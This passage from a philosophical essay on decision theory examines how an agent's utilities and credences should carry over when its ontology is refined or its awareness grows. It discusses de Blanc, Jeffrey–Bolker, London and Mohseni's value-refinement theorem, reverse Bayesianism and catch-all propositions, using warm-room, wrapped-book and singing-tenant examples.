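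De Blanc's stochastic φ corresponds to neither refinement nor elimination. In the corridor, it divides new cell 3 almost equally between old cells 2 and 3, so the proposition "old cell 2 or old cell 3" has a probability of 1 there, apart from rounding, while each of its parts has a probability of about one half. At any point of the old algebra where that proposition is true, one of its parts must also be true. So φ assigns new cell 3 a credence over old states rather than a single old state.

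We could express this with propositions by combining both vocabularies in one algebra with 4 × 5 = 20 states. Each entry in φ would then be the agent's credence in an old cell given a new one. But the agent would have to make sense of being in the second of four cells and the third of five at once, which de Blanc's procedure does not define.

Stone's theorem also doesn't determine which new proposition should be the counterpart of an old one. Suppose the diamond machine's old algebra distinguishes only carbon from everything else, and its new algebra has three states: carbon-12, carbon-14 and any other nucleus. The counterpart of "carbon" could be the first two states together or the first alone. Either choice preserves the logical relations between propositions and corresponds to a map from the three new states onto the two old ones. Choosing a counterpart for "carbon" is the same decision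 as choosing which old state carbon-14 maps to, so a designer who works with propositions instead of states still has to make it.

### A state space that changes with the algebra

Someone who prefers to define desirability on propositions can accept all this and still object to a fixed state space. The points depend on the propositions the agent has at the time. When the agent acquires a new one, the theorist can rebuild the points, and so doesn't have to list them in advance. The agent loses no preferences in the process, because it never had any about individual points. "The room is warm" can keep its desirability of 10 even if the new algebra has an entirely different set of points.

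This is a good reply to the idea that an agent needs a utility function on every state it might ever distinguish, and it counts against de Blanc's fixed domain and a literal reading of Savage's grand world. But theories with states can do the same, as Dietrich's version of Savage's theory does. If the agent valued the old state "warm" at 10, the theorist can assign that value to the set of new states that map to "warm". This set is the proposition "the room is warm" in the new algebra.

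Starting from propositions makes refinement easier to describe, because the old proposition is already in the new algebra and the theorist doesn't have to reconstruct it from a map. The advantage is smaller when it is unclear which proposition in the new algebra is the old one, as with "carbon", and it disappears when the old proposition becomes impossible.

### From ranking worlds to ranking propositions

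Recovering u assumes that a proposition's value is an average over its points. Chang (2026), in *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting*, considers agents that rank possible worlds and need a rule for extending this ranking to propositions, or sets of worlds. Logicians call this lifting the preference. Chang lists eighteen rules from the literature. Under one of them, B is at least as good as A if every world in B is at least as good as every world in A. A weaker rule requires only that for each world in A, some world in B is at least as good. Other rules compare the best worlds first and use the worst ones to break ties, or do the reverse.

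Chang illustrates the choice of rule with an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them, while the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The first programme leads to a single world, in which 200 people survive, and the second leads to one of two worlds, in which 600 or 0 survive. The second programme is better if we compare best worlds, and the first is better if we compare worst worlds. The two are equally good if we compare the average number of survivors, weighted by probability, which is 200 for both.

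People tended to choose the first programme when the description mentioned survivors and the second when it mentioned deaths. According to Chang, they ranked the worlds the same way both times but switched from comparing the programmes' worst worlds to comparing their best. This can only be part of the explanation, because neither rule uses the probabilities, and people would presumably respond differently if the chance of saving everyone were one in a thousand.

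Chang then proves that no change in the ranking of worlds can have the same effect as a change of rule. The proof assumes that both rules rank single-world propositions as the agent ranks the worlds themselves. Suppose the old rule, applied to a new ranking of worlds, always gave the same results as the new rule applied to the old ranking. The results would then agree for single worlds, so the two rankings would have to be the same, and therefore the rules would be too. In the disease example, someone who compares best worlds would prefer the first programme only if they ranked 200 survivors above 600. But they would then also prefer 200 survivors to 600 in a direct choice between those outcomes.

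The two formalisms are therefore equivalent only for agents who value a proposition by averaging over the worlds where it is true. A ranking of worlds determines a ranking of propositions only when combined with a rule, and Bolker's averaging axiom excludes many of the rules on Chang's list. For someone who compares propositions by their best worlds, "A or B" is as good as the better of the two, whereas the axiom places it strictly between them. Averaging a utility function on worlds may therefore be unable to reproduce this person's preferences among propositions. If they adopted a new ontology, a map between the old and new worlds could carry over how good each world was, but they would also need to carry over their rule.

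Averaging is not one of Chang's rules, because it requires credences and numerical utilities as well as a ranking of worlds. Chang's proof also does not apply to an atomless algebra, where no proposition contains just one world. For agents that average, a change in credences can cancel out a change in utilities. In the warm room example, we raised the credence in warmth from 0.5 to 0.75 and adjusted the desirabilities, and the agent's preferences stayed the same.

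## When a valued proposition is divided into finer ones

Refinement is the kind of ontological change that best suits the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. Suppose an agent values "the room is warm" at 10 and "the room is not warm" at 0. It then learns to distinguish rooms with warm air from rooms whose walls and floor radiate heat. For simplicity, assume that every warm room is warm in exactly one of these ways and that the agent thinks the two are equally likely.

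"The room is warm" is still a proposition after this change. It is now the disjunction of "the room has air warmth" and "the room has radiant warmth", and it can keep its desirability of 10. Unlike Dai's robot, this agent can still prefer warm rooms to cold ones before it has formed any view about the two kinds of warmth.

The averaging equation connects the old value to the new ones. If a is the desirability of air warmth, b that of radiant warmth, and q the agent's credence in air warmth given that the room is warm, then

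q × a + (1 − q) × b = 10.

If q is one half, a and b must add to 20. Suppose the agent has a fan heater, which warms the air, and a heated floor, which gives off radiant heat. The following pairs of a and b all satisfy the equation.

| Air warmth | Radiant warmth | Average | Best way to heat the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | either |
| 20 | 0 | 10 | fan heater |
| 0 | 20 | 10 | heated floor |

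In the last two rows, an agent that switches on the wrong device ends up with a room no better than a cold one. The agent can't tell from the value of 10 which row it is in. Values of 1,000 and −980 would also satisfy the equation. If the agent divided warmth into n kinds instead of two, the equation would leave n − 1 of their values free, even if all the credences were fixed.

The equation is more informative in some cases. If nothing in the agent's algebra is worth more than 10, neither kind of warmth can exceed 10, so both must be worth exactly 10. The equation also tightly limits the value of a kind that the agent considers typical. If air warmth had a probability of only 0.01 among warm rooms, and both values had to lie between 0 and 20, radiant warmth would be worth between 9.90 and 10.10, but air warmth could still be worth anything from 0 to 20. Carbon-14 makes up a minute fraction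 of all carbon, so a diamond machine could likewise value it at almost anything without noticeably changing the average for carbon as a whole.

### Passing the old value on to the parts

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that, by default, if something you value turns out to consist of other things, you should value those things as you valued the original. In its example, which is also about warmth, people want the world to be warm for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because heat is not a basic ingredient of the universe, or they could feel about the moving particles as they had felt about heat. Arbital recommends the second response and compares it to the rule that a new astronomy should still predict that the sun appears to rise.

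This example involves one thing described in two ways, so there is nothing to divide. Arbital then considers people who had treated the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing. By default, both kinds inherit the old value, which gives the pair (10, 10) in the warm room, as de Blanc's translation would. Only equal values satisfy the averaging equation whatever the agent's credences are, so an agent that adopts them never has to revise the value of warmth when it learns how common each kind is.

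But the equation does not favour this pair, and Arbital allows that people might have reasons to depart from it. They might feel differently about peppers and fireplaces once they see how different the two are. Arbital also does not claim that consistency decides the matter, since someone who stopped caring about heat altogether would be as consistent as someone who valued moving particles. The article appeals instead to the intuitions of people who have not yet made up their minds.

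One natural departure from the default fits the averaging equation only if the old proposition changes in value. Suppose a person concludes that only fireplaces ever mattered to them. They would probably keep valuing the warmth of a fireplace at 10 and give the heat of peppers 0. If they think the two equally likely, the averaging equation now gives "warmth" a value of 5. To keep it at 10, they would have to double the value of a fireplace's warmth, which seems odd when they have only lost interest in peppers. It is more sensible to accept that warmth in the old, broad sense was worth less than they had thought.

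### A model of refining one's values

The averaging equation applies at a single time, so it cannot govern this kind of change. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni 2025, revised 2026) adds a rule that relates an agent's values before a refinement to those it expects to have afterwards. The agent begins with a coarse algebra of the propositions it has considered. A larger, ideal algebra contains these and others that the agent might come to consider. Its options form a partition of acts. In a binary refinement, the agent replaces an act A with two acts, "A and B₁" and "A and B₂", where B₁ and B₂ are propositions in the ideal algebra but not in the coarse one. Binary refinements are enough for the general case, because an agent can divide an act into k parts with k − 1 of them.

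The agent does not know beforehand what values it will settle on. It has a probability distribution over u₁ and u₂, the values of the two finer acts, and over q, the probability of the first given A. London and Mohseni's refinement reflection principle requires that

U₀(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂],

where U₀(A) is the present value of the act and E is the expectation under that distribution. The act's present value must equal the value that the agent expects it to have after refinement.

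Under this principle, the value of heating the room can differ from 10 after a particular refinement. For example, an agent might think it equally likely that it will settle on (10, 0), which averages 5, or on (15, 15), which averages 15. The expected average is then 10, as the principle requires. But if the agent thinks it equally likely that it will settle on (10, 0) or (10, 10), the expected average is 7.5, and valuing heating at 10 now violates the principle. An agent that suspects its idea of warmth was too generous, and sees no chance that it was too narrow, has to lower the value of heating immediately.

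Their main theorem concerns an agent that refines the best act available to it, at no cost. If the agent satisfies the reflection principle and gives some positive probability to the two parts having different values, the expected value of its best act after refinement is strictly greater than the value of its best act before. The proof rests on the fact that the larger of two numbers is never below their average:

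max(u₁, u₂) ≥ q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂.

If q is strictly between 0 and 1, the two sides are equal only when u₁ = u₂. Since the agent thinks the values may differ, the left side has a strictly greater expectation than the right side, whose expectation is U₀(A) by the reflection principle.

In the warm room example, suppose the original act is pressing a button marked "heat", which starts either the fan heater or the heated floor at random. Suppose also that the agent thinks reflecting on its values is equally likely to lead to (10, 10), (20, 0) or (0, 20).

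| Values it settles on | Value of pressing the button | Value of the better device |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 10 | 10 |
| (20, 0) | 10 | 20 |
| (0, 20) | 10 | 20 |
| Expected value | 10 | 16.7 |

Reflection is therefore worth about 6.7 to this agent, because it can now choose the better kind of warmth instead of accepting a random mixture. When the two kinds are equally likely, the gain is half the difference between their values. Pressing the button is no better on average than it was before. An agent that expected to settle on either (12, 12) or (8, 8) would learn how much it values warmth but gain nothing, since it would heat the room in either case and would not care how.

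London and Mohseni also apply the model to conflicts between values. They consider an agent that cares about both compassion and honesty but does not know how much of one to give up for the other. To use made-up figures, suppose telling a friend the truth about a bad performance scores 10 for honesty and 2 for compassion, while staying silent scores 4 and 6. The agent then distinguishes telling the friend in private, which scores 10 and 8, from telling them in front of others, which scores 10 and −4. If it thought the two were equally likely, the average scores for telling the truth would still be 10 and 2. Telling the friend in private scores higher than silence for both values, so the agent no longer needs to weigh honesty against compassion. Refinement won't always produce such an option, but the agent has some chance of finding one unless it was already certain that none existed.

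In another of their examples, an arborist and a baker bargain over what both treat as a single good, and a fair bargain gives each half. On reflection, they find that the good has two separable aspects, one of which matters only to the arborist and the other only to the baker. Each can then get everything they care about, which doubles both their payoffs. The gains are smaller when the two people weight the aspects more similarly, and there are none if they weight them identically.

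Reflection usually takes time and effort. Suppose this means the same loss for every refinement, and each refinement is expected to bring a smaller gain than the one before. London and Mohseni show that the agent should then continue as long as the next expected gain is at least as large as the loss. With expected gains of 6.7, 2 and 0.5 and a loss of 1.5 each time, it should refine twice, for a net gain of 5.7. The rule can fail if the gains don't shrink. If a first distinction brought a gain of only 0.5 but made possible a second that brought 5, an agent that looked only one step ahead would stop too early.

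### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the agent can choose between the parts. If a thermostat controls both devices and the agent cannot override it, discovering that air warmth is worth 20 and radiant warmth 0 leaves the agent with an expected value of 10. This limits what the theorem can show about changes of ontology. New physics often reveals distinctions that nobody can act on, but the agent still has to decide how to value the outcomes they separate, if only to compare gambles that give those outcomes different probabilities.

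The finer propositions also have to exist before the agent thinks of them. London and Mohseni place them in the ideal algebra, which stays fixed while the agent's own algebra grows inside it. Nobody has to know this algebra in advance, whereas de Blanc's programmer would have to know every possible model. But the theorist still describes the change using a domain that already contains every distinction the agent could later draw, much as Dietrich does with his underlying objective states.

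It is also unclear how an agent could have a probability distribution over the values of propositions it has never considered. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, defend something similar for people deciding whether to have a child. They are replying to the philosopher Laurie Paul, who argues that standard decision theory cannot guide such choices because people cannot know what parenthood is like until they experience it. On Steele and Stefánsson's account, prospective parents expect to become aware of new distinctions. For example, someone might realise only later that how much they enjoy company as a parent depends on how sociable their child is. Prospective parents cannot name this factor now, but they can ask how someone just like them but more aware would judge parenthood. They can also observe people who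 already have children and recall how similar past decisions turned out.

This seems reasonable for parenthood and changes of career, which many people have already been through. It is less convincing for an agent that is the first to adopt a new physics. Such an agent might know that its concepts have split before and that it usually kept valuing most of the parts, but this would give it only a vague idea of how u₁ and u₂ are distributed. The theorem can show that reflection has some value without a precise distribution, but the agent needs one to work out how much value, and therefore whether reflection is worth the effort.

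London and Mohseni assume in their proof that both parts have positive probability. The agent is therefore certain that refinement will not show the act, or either part of it, to be impossible. Without this assumption, u₁ or u₂ might be undefined, since an impossible proposition has no desirability.

A refinement can also change an agent's beliefs about old propositions. When the agent first thinks of radiant heat, it may remember that the building has thick stone walls, which stay cold for days, and become less confident that the room will be warm tonight. It has received no new report about the room, but the new distinction makes something it already knew relevant. This agent violates Dietrich's rule that old probabilities keep their ratios, yet it does not seem irrational. One could split the change into a pure refinement followed by an inference about the walls, but the agent might well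 take both steps at once.

### The same result with states and outcomes

London and Mohseni work in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework and leave equivalent results for Savage's theory to future research. Such a result is easy to sketch, at least for the warm room. There would be two states, one in which the button would start the fan heater and one in which it would start the heated floor.

| | Button would start the fan | Button would start the floor |
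|---|---|---|
| Press the button | air warmth: u₁ | radiant warmth: u₂ |
| Switch on the fan | air warmth: u₁ | air warmth: u₁ |
| Switch on the floor | radiant warmth: u₂ | radiant warmth: u₂ |

The expected utility of pressing the button is the average of u₁ and u₂, and the better of the other two acts is worth at least as much. If the agent's earlier utility for "warm room" equalled the average it expected to reach, the rest of the proof is unchanged. The theorist must let the agent replace the single outcome "warm room" with two finer ones, but Dietrich's version of Savage's theory already lets outcomes change. The two values of Jones's convertible obeyed the same constraint in Savage's theory, so the constraint on the finer values isn't peculiar to propositions either.

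Propositions still make the change easier to describe, because "the room is warm" belongs to both algebras, but that does not help the agent choose between (20, 0) and (0, 20).

### Why present values should match expected ones

London and Mohseni's argument depends heavily on the reflection principle, which connects the old value to the new ones. The usual case for such principles appeals to deference. If you expect to value heating at 12 after thinking about it more carefully, and you regard your later self as a better judge, it is hard to see why you should value it at 10 now. Steele and Stefánsson state their version conditionally. On the supposition that you will value an outcome at some level once you are more aware, you should value it at that level today. They use Jeffrey's equation to derive from this that your present value should be the average of your possible later values, weighted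 by your credence that you will hold each one.

The derivation also assumes you are certain that your awareness will grow and that nothing else will make you a worse judge. It assumes you expect your credences about the relevant events to stay the same, and that you don't care which values you end up with. The resulting formula uses the same credences about your later values whatever you choose. This is doubtful for parenthood, because having a child often changes a parent's values.

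Steele and Stefánsson trace the principle to a more general one about preferences. They defend the general principle by arguing that an agent who violates it can be led into a sure loss. Suppose the agent values having the button pressed at 10 units of desirability, but is certain that it will value this at 8 after reflection and that it will not be able to choose the device. Tonight it would give up 9 units for the right to have the button pressed tomorrow. After reflecting, it would trade the right back for 8.5, losing 0.5 units without heating the room.

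However, an agent that expected someone to hypnotise it into disliking heat would be open to the same trick, and it would have no reason to start disliking heat now. A predictable loss shows that the agent's present and later values disagree, but not which of them should change. Steele and Stefánsson accept that people should defer only to later selves who are more enlightened, and say that their principle may therefore rarely apply. If an experience might turn you into a different sort of person, they recommend considering only futures in which your awareness grows in an orderly way.

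An agent therefore has to be able to tell insight from a mere change of taste before it can apply the principle. In the warm room, it needs some idea of what would make it correct to settle on (20, 0) instead of (0, 20). The principle does not supply this, because it only constrains what the agent expects before the refinement. The agent can then settle on any pair it had thought possible without violating the principle.

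### Discovering a value and choosing one

London and Mohseni describe the agent as observing the values of the finer acts, as one might observe the result of an experiment. On this reading, the theorem closely resembles the familiar result that free information about the world never lowers the expected utility of a person's best choice. The agent could spend an hour in a room heated by the fan and another in a room with a heated floor, and find the second much more comfortable.

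But if the agent wanted comfort, finding out which kind of warmth produces it is ordinary learning. The people in Arbital's example want the world to be warm for its own sake, not for how it feels. They could learn what the two kinds of warmth feel like by spending an hour in each room, but it is unclear what they could observe to learn how much each kind is worth.

Bradley (2017), in *Changing Your Mind*, distinguishes between revising an existing opinion, forming an opinion where there was none, and extending one's attitudes to prospects one has just become aware of. The experiment analogy tends to obscure these differences. An agent that has just divided warmth in two has to extend its attitudes, and it may have no earlier opinion about radiant warmth to uncover.

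If the agent is instead free to choose the values, the theorem's measure of success, an increase in expected value, no longer shows that the agent is better off. The gain is half the difference between the two values, so an agent seeking a larger gain could choose 1,000 for air warmth and −980 for radiant warmth, which still average 10. After switching on the fan, it would count itself better off by 990, but it would have the same fan and the same room as an agent that chose 20 and 0.

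Unsettled values can also be described without treating them as hidden facts. *Revising incomplete attitudes* represents an agent without firm opinions by a set of permissible probability and desirability functions, and uses it to describe how agents make up their minds, as opposed to changing them. In the warm room, the set might contain one desirability function for each of the three pairs. All three functions assign 10 to heating the room, so the agent can still decide to heat it. They assign different values to the devices, and the agent could make up its mind by ruling some of the functions out. Since the functions have no probabilities attached, the agent can't use them to calculate a figure like 6.7 for the worth of reflection. Two agents could start with the same set, reflect equally carefully and choose different devices, and the averaging equation would not show that either had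 made a mistake.

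## When possibilities appear that the agent had never considered

Refinement divides propositions the agent already has. An agent may also think of something that none of its old propositions seemed to cover. Philosophers call both changes awareness growth, which means coming to consider propositions for the first time.

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, Chloé de Canson uses the example of a wrapped book to distinguish three kinds of awareness growth. The recipient thinks the book may be a novel or a collection of poems, and has never heard of short stories. In orthogonal growth, they realise that it could be a paperback or a hardback, which divides both old possibilities. In internal growth, they learn that poems can be in prose as well as in verse, which divides only one of them. In lateral growth, they learn of short stories, which are neither novels nor poems.

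In the first two cases, the averaging equation still connects old values to new ones. But short stories are not a kind of novel or poetry collection. The person needs a credence and a desirability for them, and the equation connects neither to the credences and desirabilities the person had before. Philosophers and economists have written far more about the credence than about the desirability.

### Keeping the old ratios

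The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule in 2013 that they called reverse Bayesianism. When an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, its credences in the old ones should stay in the same ratios. If P is the agent's credence function before the change and P⁺ the one after it, then for old propositions A and B

P⁺(A)/P⁺(B) = P(A)/P(B).

Suppose the person has a credence of 0.6 that the book is a novel and 0.4 that it is poems, then realises it could also be short stories and gives that possibility 0.2. The rule keeps the old ratio between the other two, so they share the remaining 0.8 as 0.48 and 0.32. This is the reverse of conditionalisation, because if the person later learned that the book was not a collection of short stories, conditionalising would restore 0.6 and 0.4. The rule doesn't determine how much credence the new possibility should get.

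It also leaves the value of "novel or poems" unchanged, provided that the novel and the poems each keep their own value. If a novel is worth 10 to this person and poems are worth 5, "novel or poems" is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 before the change and (0.48 × 10 + 0.32 × 5)/0.8 = 8 after it. The value of the present as a whole becomes 6.4 + 0.2s, where s is the value of short stories, so it stays at 8 only if s is 8.

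However, a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give the example of someone who sees their partner, who had claimed to be working late, enter their best friend's house. They become convinced that the two are having an affair rather than just being warm friends. Another friend then suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party, which the person had not considered. An affair now seems less likely relative to warm friendship, and changing the ratio looks rational. Steele and Stefánsson allow that the rule may hold in the models its defenders had in mind, where the new possibilities are inconsistent with the old states or theories.

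Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, uses a pair of examples to raise a different problem. You are staying with Bob, a tenant who shares a flat with his landlord, and hear someone singing in the shower. Your credence is 0.5 that it is the landlord and 0.5 that it is Bob. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so your credence that a tenant is singing is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. Since "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" had equal credences, the rule requires them to stay equal, which leaves no credence for another tenant singing.

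Restricting the rule to mutually exclusive propositions doesn't help. The landlord and "a tenant" are mutually exclusive and cover every case, so both must stay at 0.5. The landlord and Bob are also mutually exclusive, so Bob must have 0.5 as well, which again leaves nothing for the other tenant.

In Mahtani's second example, you are about to see a fair coin tossed and believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge on that side instead. This example has the same logical structure as the first, but the two seem to call for different responses. The table uses an illustrative probability of 0.2 for the new possibility in both cases.

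| In the flat | With the coin | Credence before (both) | Credence after (flat) | Credence after (coin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord is singing | Heads | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Bob is singing | Tails, with a lion | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Another tenant is singing | Tails, with Stonehenge | none | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A tenant is singing | Tails | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

In the flat case, your credences in the landlord and Bob keep their ratio, as do your credences in heads and tails in the coin case. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction on the rule could produce both results, because you start with the same credences in both cases.

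### Attempts to save the rule

An early version of a restricted rule kept the ratio of your credences in A and B only if the growth in awareness was evidentially irrelevant to A versus B. It counts as irrelevant if the new possibilities exclude both A and B, or if A and B have their old ratio conditional on the new possibilities. This version gives the right result for the flat but not for the coin. Heads and the lion both exclude Stonehenge, so the rule would keep them equal, at 0.4 each. Your credence in tails would then rise to 0.6, even though you know the coin is fair.

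In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson respond to Mahtani by adding a second condition. The agent's new credences in A and in B, conditional on things being as it previously supposed, must equal its old credences in them. The coin example fails this condition, because your new credence in heads, conditional on "heads or a lion", is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and your old one was 0.5. The restricted principle avoids a wrong answer here only because it no longer applies. Steele and Stefánsson acknowledge that the principle follows from its conditions by logic alone and is not a substantive norm. An agent would also have to settle its new credences before it could check whether the conditions hold.

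Defenders of the original rule, who according to de Canson include the philosopher Joe Roussos, can instead divide the change into two stages. The agent first makes room for the new possibility while keeping the old ratios, then revises its credences as it would after ordinary learning. A person who thinks of a surprise party would first lower their credence in the other explanations proportionally, and only then reconsider how likely an affair is. Steele and Stefánsson object that the second stage would be an odd kind of learning, with nothing to prompt it. Mahtani points out that in the flat example, the first stage would give the other tenant a credence of 0, which conditionalisation can never raise. Another weakness is that, apart from such zeros, a suitable second stage can lead to any final credences, so the rule constrains only an intermediate state that the agent may never have been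 in.

Mahtani's own explanation is that you had an attitude to the other tenant all along. Hearing that another tenant lives there will hardly surprise you if this is your first visit and the building looks communal, but it will astonish you if you have often stayed in the flat and know both men well. Such dispositions could also explain why you respond differently to the flat and the coin. This explanation is plausible for possibilities that a person could easily have thought of, but Mahtani leaves aside radically new concepts, which matter most in an ontological crisis. It is hard to see what disposition towards quantum states an agent could have if it had only ever modelled classical atoms.

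### What the usual arguments support

In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew asks what the standard arguments for conditionalisation imply when an agent's awareness grows without new evidence. These arguments all support the same rule for ordinary learning, but they support three different rules for awareness growth.

Some of these arguments support no constraint. One compares plans for revising credences by the expected utility of the choices they would lead to. To calculate this, the agent needs to know which credences each plan would recommend in each possible world. Its worlds specify what evidence it would receive, but not how its awareness would grow. To describe the ways its awareness might grow, the agent would already have to be aware of the new possibilities.

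Arguments from sure loss support the weak constraint that an agent's present credences must be a weighted average of those it might adopt later. For example, someone with a credence of 1/2 that their friend Jan is on the political left could plan to lower it to 5/12 if they learn to distinguish socialists from communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if they learn to distinguish two kinds of conservative. Neither change has any rationale, but the plan satisfies the constraint because 1/2 is the average of 5/12 and 7/12.

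The third rule requires the agent to keep its old credences unchanged. Pettigrew finds this too strict. Suppose you know of only three political positions, liberal, centrist and conservative. You have no information about Jan, so you give a credence of 1/3 to Jan holding each one. You then learn that liberals divide into ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, as you would have if you had known of them from the start, and your credence that Jan is a liberal would rise to 1/2. Pettigrew concludes that reason constrains our response to new possibilities much less than our response to new evidence.

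### Whether the space of possibilities grows

De Canson denies the assumption made so far, that short stories were missing from the person's algebra. If the algebra contains "novel or poems", it must also contain the negation, "neither a novel nor poems". This catch-all proposition covers whatever the person has not thought of. Learning about short stories divides it into "short stories" and "something else still". If the person had credences of 0.48 in a novel, 0.32 in poems and 0.2 in something else, they might now divide the 0.2 into 0.15 for short stories and 0.05 for something else still, and the other two credences would stay the same.

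On this view, all growth in awareness is refinement, in which the agent learns to draw finer distinctions. The certain proposition represents what is necessarily true, which does not change when someone becomes aware of a new possibility, such as short stories.

Critics doubt that an agent can have a credence in a proposition whose content it cannot specify. Bradley asks on what basis anyone could choose the number, and the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon called the problem one of "utter intractability". De Canson replies that we can know a good deal about a catch-all without knowing what falls under it. If the book comes from a friend who loves experimental literature, it is probably neither a novel nor a collection of poems. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may be confident that no one has yet formulated the right one. Ordinary propositions can also be obscure.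 A layperson who hears of two candidate theories in fundamental physics may understand them no better than the phrase "some other theory".

These examples are a good reply to the claim that a catch-all can never have a reasonable credence. Steele and Stefánsson have a different worry, which is that an agent may not be able to make sense of every other way the world might be, even though they accept that propositions can be more or less abstract. The agent would seem to need some grasp of the whole space of possibilities to know what remains once its own are removed. Steele and Stefánsson also want to describe agents who don't suspect they have missed anything.

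In their model, the agent starts with a finite set of basic propositions, such as "the film is French" and "the film is a thriller". Its possibilities are the combinations of truth values that it regards as consistent. When it acquires a new basic proposition, a new space of possibilities replaces the old one. Several economists also let the state space grow. Steele and Stefánsson draw on work by Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper, which uses a family of separate spaces, with maps from more detailed spaces to less detailed ones. Bradley's model has a background algebra containing every possibility the modeller can conceive of, and a smaller algebra for the agent.

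This dispute matters for the thesis that ontological crises come from a fixed state space, because if de Canson is right, even an agent that values propositions has a fixed space of possibilities. Like London and Mohseni's ideal algebra, that space already contains every distinction the agent will ever draw, although nobody has to list them in advance. If instead the space itself changes, nothing has to be fixed in advance, but the theorist must explain what makes a proposition in the new space the same as one in the old. De Canson considers it an advantage of the refinement view that every old proposition persists, so this question does not arise.

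Someone who uses states has the same choice. They can include a state called "something else" and divide it later, or let the state space grow as these economists do.

Neither view helps an agent that is convinced its possibilities are exhaustive. De Canson considers a person who thinks a book is necessarily either a novel or poems, and classes the mistake as a familiar failure to recognise what is logically possible. In Bolker's theory, "neither" would then be the impossible proposition for this person, so it would have no desirability and could not be divided. The diamond machine that could consider only universes made of classical atoms was in the same position.

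### What the catch-all is worth

If an agent in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework does leave room for "something else", it must also assign that possibility a desirability, and the value it chooses can determine what it does. Steele and Stefánsson discuss a policymaker considering solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has tried this on the scale required, and the policymaker suspects it could have effects nobody has thought of.

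Suppose the scheme is worth 10 on average over the consequences the policymaker can describe, and refraining is worth 4 whatever happens. The table gives the desirability of going ahead under different assumptions about the catch-all.

| Credence in the catch-all if the scheme goes ahead | Catch-all worth 0 | Catch-all worth −30 | Catch-all worth −60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

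The policymaker should go ahead in three of the six cases and refrain in the other three, although the cases don't differ in anything the policymaker can describe. A lower credence in the catch-all doesn't remove the difficulty, because even at 0.01, a figure below −590 would reverse the ranking.

One can sometimes infer this figure from an agent's preferences. If the policymaker would go ahead given any of the consequences they can name, but decides against it overall, they must think badly of the ones they cannot name. This inference describes the policymaker's attitude but gives them no reason for it. Steele and Stefánsson compare several places such a reason might come from. Karni and Vierø suggest that the value of a catch-all reflects how much the agent likes being surprised, and Laurie Paul similarly suggests that prospective parents might consider the value of discovery itself. Steele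 and Stefánsson regard this approach as a last resort, because it reduces everything unforeseen to a feeling about surprise. That seems right for the policymaker, because how much they like surprises has little to do with whether the scheme would cause a drought.

The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin instead rely on experience, which suggests that the unexpected consequences of interventions in the environment are bad. Steele and Stefánsson would consider only experience with similar decisions. For example, someone changing career might recall that earlier moves brought some moderately good surprises and some moderately bad ones.

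Past surprises are useful evidence as long as the agent can still judge how good or bad they were. A drought, for example, is bad by standards the policymaker already has. De Canson's physicist can also be confident that some unknown theory is true, but the failure of past theories is little evidence of how much there will be to value in the world the next theory describes.

Even a reasonable value for the catch-all may need revising once the agent discovers what it contained. Suppose the person with the wrapped book had valued "something else" at 5 and now gives three quarters of its credence to short stories. If they decide that short stories are worth 10, the averaging equation requires 0.75 × 10 + 0.25r = 5, so the value r of whatever remains is −10. It would be strange to start dreading the unknown genres because one of them turned out well. As with the heat of chili peppers, the person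 would do better to revise the old value of 5, which was too low.

### Reflection on future preferences

The reflection principles from the discussion of refinement can also cover a catch-all. For credences, Steele and Stefánsson require that if an agent expects only to become more aware, its current credences match the average of those it expects to have later. This is a weaker requirement than keeping the old ratios between credences. Suppose you give sunshine and cloud 0.4 each and some unknown kind of weather 0.2. You could think it equally likely that your credences in sunshine and cloud will become 0.6 and 0.2 or 0.2 and 0.6. Your expected credences are still 0.4 and 0.4, but you are certain their ratio will change.

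Their principle for preferences is that if you predict that you will only become more aware before some later time, you should not predict that you will then rank two actions differently. Suppose you would rather go to the beach than stay at home, but expect to prefer staying at home once you know what the unknown weather is. You should then be willing to pay now to remove the option of staying at home, which means paying to prevent yourself from acting on better information.

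Paying to limit one's future choices is not always foolish. Steele and Stefánsson mention a father of toddlers who has a vasectomy so that he won't later give in to the temptation to have another child. He remembers the sleepless nights more vividly now than he will then, so his present self may be the better judge, whereas in the beach example the later self knows more.

The principle limits how a cautious agent can justify its caution. The policymaker cannot prefer the scheme today and refrain only because they expect to regret it once they understand more. They have to include that expectation in the present value of the catch-all, so they need some idea of how they will evaluate the scheme later. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that geoengineering on a planetary scale might even change the global community's fundamental values, in which case the principle would not apply. They also take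 an agent's basic ends as given and study how it should reason about achieving them. The principle therefore offers little guidance to an agent whose new ontology has made its ends unclear.

### Values attached to equivalent propositions

Mahtani's flat example also illustrates a problem about value that arises without any catch-all. Thinking of another tenant refines "a tenant is singing" but adds a possibility alongside "Bob is singing". Before you thought of another tenant, the two propositions were equivalent for you, so they had the same credence and the same desirability.

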